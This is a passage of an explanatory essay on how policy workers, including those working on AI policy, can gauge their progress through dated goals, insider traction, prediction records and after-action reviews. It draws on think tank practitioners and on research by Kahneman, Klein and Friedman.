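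How far someone should follow this depends on how confident they are about the timing. Suppose a PhD takes five years, gives a person no influence while they study, and doubles their influence afterwards. If the key decisions are equally likely to come in three years or in ten, the PhD doesn't change their expected influence, because it removes their influence if the decisions come early and doubles it if they come late. If early decisions are more likely than late ones, skipping the PhD gives them more expected influence.

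These figures are invented too, and they overstate the case for the PhD by leaving out what the person would learn in five years of work. On the other hand, students can advise officials while they study, and 80,000 Hours points out that some research roles and many policy fellowships require an advanced degree. Someone six months from finishing one is also in a different position from someone about to start.

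Zwetsloot thinks many academics wait too long to move into policy because they want to understand their subject a little better first. But it is hard to learn from outside which questions officials need answered. One of his colleagues, who had been a fellow in Congress, used to say that an aide's job is "to mobilize expertise", not to be the expert. An aide who knows enough about AI to recognize what they don't know, and whom to call, can be useful well before finishing a doctorate.

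Short timelines also weaken the case for patience with a particular project. A "water on stone" campaign that needs ten years is of little use for a decision due in three. Someone who expects an early decision might therefore focus mostly on proposals that officials could adopt by then. But forecasts of AI progress can be wrong, and a person who works at an unsustainable pace for three years may be too exhausted to help if the decision comes in year six.

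## What can policy workers use to judge their progress in the meantime?

Because final results take years, policy workers look for earlier signs of progress, such as an aide asking for a second briefing. Practitioners recommend several of these signs, based mostly on their own experience, and all of them can mislead.

### A goal with a date

Schneider said in his ChinaTalk interview that congressional staff and think tank researchers have no profit-and-loss statement. A company that stops doing anything new loses customers and eventually closes, but a policy office can carry on. Policy workers can instead judge their progress against their answer to Zwetsloot's question about what they want to be different in two years.

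Policy workers should define their goal as an outcome that someone can check, such as "by December 2028, AI companies in this state must report serious accidents within three days," rather than a subject such as "AI incident reporting." They can also work backwards from that outcome to the officials who would have to act. Kumar Garg, a former White House aide on science policy, recalled asking colleagues what they hoped to achieve by flying in sixty mayors. They told him that the visit was the goal. He got the guest list and used the visit to pitch policies to the mayors.

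People can miss a two-year goal for reasons that have little to do with their ability. Garg described White House jobs in which a threatened airport strike pushes out everything an aide had planned for the day. Congressional aides also work for an elected boss, who may want something different. Two years is also a short time to pass a law. Todd Moss and Ben Leo, two think tank researchers, started pushing for a new US development finance agency in 2011. By 2013 their effort had led to testimony before a Senate committee, but Congress didn't create the agency until 2018.

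Missing a target date for a new law is weak evidence of failure. A newcomer could instead choose a goal closer to their own work, such as getting two committee offices to mark up a draft.

### From activity to effect

Moss now runs the Energy for Growth Hub, a nonprofit that works to end energy poverty. Every January he receives "impact reports" from think tanks, and in *What is Think Tank impact?* he complains that many of them only count events held and reports published. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, likewise concludes in *How Think Tanks Measure Their Effectiveness and Impact* (2023) that most organisations use measures that do little to help them judge their effectiveness, often because they lack the money, expertise or time to do better.

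Moss divides a think tank's work into six steps: inputs, outputs, influence, impact, results and the ultimate goal. He plans backwards from the goal and tracks progress forwards from the inputs. By "impact" he means a concrete change, such as a new rule, that the think tank can trace partly to its own work. That is narrower than counterfactual impact, so "adoption" is a clearer name here.

Suppose a researcher writes a two-page memo recommending that AI companies report serious accidents to a state office within three days. The researcher's salary and time are inputs. The memo is an output, and so are its 4,000 downloads if none of the readers can act on it. Influence begins when a committee aide asks for a briefing and then for draft wording. Adoption comes when the state makes the three-day deadline binding. The intended result is that officials learn of a fault in time to warn other companies,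 and the ultimate goal is that AI systems hurt fewer people.

The later steps matter most and are the hardest to interpret. After the rule is adopted, reported accidents might rise because companies have started to report them, even as AI systems become safer, or they might fall because companies are hiding them. The researcher would do better to choose in advance a measure closer to the rule's purpose, such as the number of days between an accident and a warning to other companies.

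An example with invented odds shows how much each signal is worth. Suppose half of such memos are followed by a request for a briefing, a fifth of those requests are followed by a rule, and half of those rules reduce harm. A new memo then has a 5% chance of preceding a useful rule. The aide's request raises that chance to only 10%, and adoption raises it to 50%. None of these figures shows whether the rule would have passed without the memo.

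Counting activity is a poor way to judge progress, and it does harm if it leads people to do more of whatever they count. Moss thinks one phone call with the right person can be more useful than 100 meetings, and that a single White House request for a five-minute call can matter more than testifying to a congressional subcommittee ten times. He and several other organisations helped to end the World Bank's ban on nuclear power projects without publishing a report or holding a public event, so an evaluator who counted publications would have scored that campaign at zero. His campaign for the development finance agency produced five appearances before Congress, four papers and at least 17 blog posts.

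Moss warns that real campaigns never go through the steps in order. He also accepts that attribution is weaker for the later steps, since prices or investment may change for reasons unrelated to the new rule.

### Traction with insiders

In the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*, Moss told Zwetsloot that the biggest sign he uses to decide whether to persist with a project or change course is "gaining traction with people on the inside". Long before he publishes an idea, he takes it to officials who have the problem he wants to solve. They usually tell him why it won't work. He comes back with answers to their objections, and over several rounds some sceptics become curious and then become allies.

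His main example is Bob Corker, a Republican senator from Tennessee who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Moss and Leo wanted to replace the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, a small agency that supported private projects in poorer countries, with a larger one that had more tools. At their first meeting, Corker called it a terrible idea and told them why. They answered his objections and changed parts of the plan. By the third conversation, one of Corker's staff was bringing them ideas for improving it.

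Corker became the bill's lead sponsor, and one of his aides led the drafting. Congress passed the bill in October 2018, and the new agency opened in early 2020 with a $60 billion credit limit. Corker's earlier rejection had been more useful than polite interest, because it gave Moss and Leo specific objections to answer. The staff member's suggestions were an even stronger sign of progress, since busy aides seldom spend time improving a proposal they expect to drop.

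However, *How Might Think Tanks Make Real Things Happen?*, Moss's longer account for the Center for Global Development, gives another reason for Corker's change of mind. He warmed to the plan as it evolved, but also as parts of the White House signalled interest. Officials there wanted a response to China's spending on infrastructure abroad. Dozens of other people had promoted the idea, and the ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group, sent supporters to more than 200 congressional offices. An idea can therefore gain traction because the politics have changed rather than because the advocate has been persuasive.

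A lack of traction can also mislead. President Trump's first budget proposed closing the old agency, and in the first half of 2017 the signs looked so "dismal" to Moss that he expected to shelve the idea for at least four years. The law passed the following year. Moss tells this story because it ended well, but he describes the failure rate in his work as "huge". He doesn't say how many proposals won over an aide by the third meeting and then failed.

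Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether access leads to support. In one of their four experiments, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern lobbied in a Southern state. The researchers randomly chose 24 legislators for him to brief and, for each of them, four of 16 bills on veterans' affairs. He met 22 of the 24 in person, but legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills chosen for his briefings, compared with 16.3% in the control group.

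After adjustment for differences between the bills, the gap was small enough to be due to chance, though the results were also consistent with a benefit of up to about three percentage points. A nonpartisan legislative staff member who gave the same information seemed to do much better, with 26.7% support, but adjustment cut that advantage to four points, which could also be due to chance.

In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists in a Northern state sent legislators information about education funding and looked for supportive tweets, but found no effect. Several offices replied with form emails thanking the lobbyist for sharing his views, which an optimistic advocate might have recorded as interest.

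These results are a good reason not to treat a meeting as influence. They don't show that Moss's method fails, because the bills were already written. The lobbyists were asking for public support and had little chance to shape the text, which Moss and Leo spent years doing with Corker's office.

Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, suggest counting how often policymakers return calls or ask for advice, and describe a scorecard that weights a politician's actions by how much they help. In their sample scorecard, attending an event earns one point, speaking at one earns three, and meeting other policymakers to raise the issue earns five. The scorecard is better than counting meetings, but its weights depend on the advocate's judgement. They also leave open whether cultivating champions is worthwhile and whether a group's capacity for advocacy predicts later wins.

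Even a proposal that gains real support may lose its purpose along the way. Aides might become enthusiastic about the accident-reporting memo as soon as the researcher makes the deadline voluntary. Before each round of changes, the researcher could write down which parts the rule needs in order to work, so that a series of friendly compromises doesn't remove them unnoticed. A proposal that insiders like may also still do harm once it becomes law.

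Moss's test also suits some strategies better than others. People who organise protests, for example, may be making progress while officials still refuse to see them. In a comment under the interview, a campaigner for research on ME and long Covid argued that patients cannot achieve much with officials unless they also build public pressure, and credited protests in Germany with helping to win a research programme worth €50 million a year.

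### Many bets and trusted peers

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge a whole set of grants together, over the longest feasible period. Nobody can know in advance which campaign will succeed, so a good funder backs many different ones and accepts frequent failures in return for a few notable successes. Early victories can mislead, because a win in one state may be a fluke or may alert opponents elsewhere.

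This works less well for one person. Suppose a skilled funder's grants succeed 10% of the time and a weaker funder's succeed 5% of the time. After 100 grants each, the skilled funder has a 79% chance of at least eight successes and the weaker one has a 13% chance, so their records distinguish them fairly well. Two researchers with the same odds might complete only five major projects each. The stronger researcher would then have a 41% chance of at least one success and the weaker one a 23% chance, so most researchers at either skill level would have no successes.

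An individual can get a larger sample by counting smaller efforts, such as every memo sent to an official, or by pooling results with colleagues. But a single election can end all of a team's projects, and people who want a better record may choose small, easy tasks. Someone who expects most bets in a portfolio to fail can also explain away any number of failures. It helps to list the bets when making them and to keep abandoned ones on the list.

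Teles and Schmitt go further and advise funders to evaluate advocates instead of particular campaigns. In their view, a good advocate notices when conditions change and responds. Moss and Leo did this after the 2016 election, when they put less emphasis on development in poor countries and more on American economic and strategic competitiveness. An individual can apply the same test by asking what they did differently after their last setback. This test suits individuals better than the portfolio does, since a person may face several setbacks in a year. But someone can adapt so readily that they end up promoting whatever is popular.

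Reputation among peers is another sign of progress. Teles and Schmitt think that people who work on an issue usually develop a reasonably accurate sense of whose work is good and whom policymakers take seriously. But they say honest answers are hard to get, because rivals for the same funding may be too harsh, friends may be too generous, and all advocates have reasons to exaggerate their own importance. People also tend to admit their difficulties only to those they trust. Peers can also be slow to recognise a new approach. MoveOn, an online campaign group founded in 1998, met scepticism for years because it asked members for many small actions instead of following the usual membership model.

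Peers may not see the most effective work. Most of Moss's policy work consists of one- or two-page memos that he writes for a particular official and never publishes. He wants officials to regard the change as their own, and claiming credit in public could undermine the policy and permanently end the relationship. An adviser who works this way may therefore have a weaker reputation than a colleague who is often on television. The adviser could keep a private, dated record of what they sent, to whom, and what happened next. They could check their memory against it and share parts of it with a manager or funder.

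### When to trust experience

Teles and Schmitt believe that evaluating advocacy depends on trained judgement. They compare a good evaluator to a foreign intelligence analyst who pieces together official statistics, trusted contacts and even known lies. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein give reasons for caution about trusting such judgement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but ended up agreeing on most points.

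Kahneman and Klein concluded that people develop reliable intuition only when their environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns work under both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive. Kahneman did not have these conditions when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he knew how each one would perform, but reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value.

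Kahneman and Klein describe long-term political forecasting as close to a "zero-validity" environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They also cite a review that lists intelligence analysis among the professions in which experienced people performed poorly, so intelligence analysts are an awkward model for evaluators.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for specific tasks. Kahneman and Klein found that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others. A committee aide who sees dozens of bills a year may become good at telling whether a chair is serious about one, because the answer arrives within weeks, but gets almost no practice at predicting whether a law will prevent accidents five years later. The aide may feel equally confident about both judgments. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and people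 who succeed by luck are especially likely to mistake it for skill.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had a knack for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands, and infected them. A policy adviser could make a similar mistake by deciding that one party's offices are hostile and never contacting them. Their lack of support would then seem to prove the adviser right.

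### Predictions, reviews and questions

Policy workers can get some of the missing feedback by writing down predictions and checking them later. Before sending the accident-reporting memo, a policy worker might put a 40% chance on an aide asking for draft wording within a month and a 10% chance on the clause surviving committee. After 20 or 30 such predictions, they can see whether events they called 40% likely happened about 40% of the time.

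There is good evidence that policy professionals need this. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman collected more than 60,000 judgements from nearly 2,000 military and civilian national security officials. When they thought a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. They were also too ready to believe the statements they were given. When Friedman put opposite versions of the same question to different officials, the average probabilities they gave added up to 110% instead of 100%. The memo's author should therefore also estimate the chance that the committee drops the clause, and think about how that might happen.

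Friedman then tested a remedy by having some officials, chosen at random, spend about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. He scored everyone by the squared gap between their stated probability and the truth, so lower was better. The trained officials averaged 0.274 and the others 0.291. This was a clear improvement, but answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, better than either group.

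The officials took only one survey, so Friedman could not tell whether the benefit lasted. He also asked about world affairs rather than the officials' own projects, where hope might distort their answers further. Good predictions would show that the memo's author understands the committee, but not that the memo changed the committee's decision.

Kahneman and Klein see promise in the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member takes two minutes to write down why. It draws on research suggesting that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. After a campaign, teams can write after-action reports, as the military does. Teles recommended this in *A shield not a sword*, Firetail's later interview with him and Schmitt, and warned that people almost always read too much into political success. Reviewers should therefore examine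 wins as well as losses, and ask whether a poor strategy might have succeeded by luck. Teles also worries that measures meant for learning turn into audits once donors start looking at them, so individuals have reason to keep their prediction records separate from their performance reviews.

People can also ask those who used their work. The memo's author could ask the aide which parts were useful, who else had sent something similar, and what the office would have done without it. Moss and Leo learned only later that the bill's drafters had started from their 35-page 2015 paper. Moss advises job applicants to ask a prospective employer what a published op-ed was meant to achieve, and thinks most people will admit if it had no effect.

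Moss suggests a harder test for funders in Policy Unstuck's *The 4 signs of a highly effective think tank*. Because anyone can claim credit once a policy has changed, he would ask how the idea evolved and when it almost died. Detailed answers are good evidence that someone was closely involved, though the campaign might have succeeded without them.

Moss bases these suggestions on experience, whereas Friedman tested his training in a randomised experiment. The people who used a memo may also give unreliable answers. An aide may overstate the memo's influence out of politeness, or may have come to think of the idea as their own, which is what an adviser like Moss was hoping for. The memo's author can reduce the politeness problem by having a colleague ask the questions, and by also asking offices that ignored the memo.
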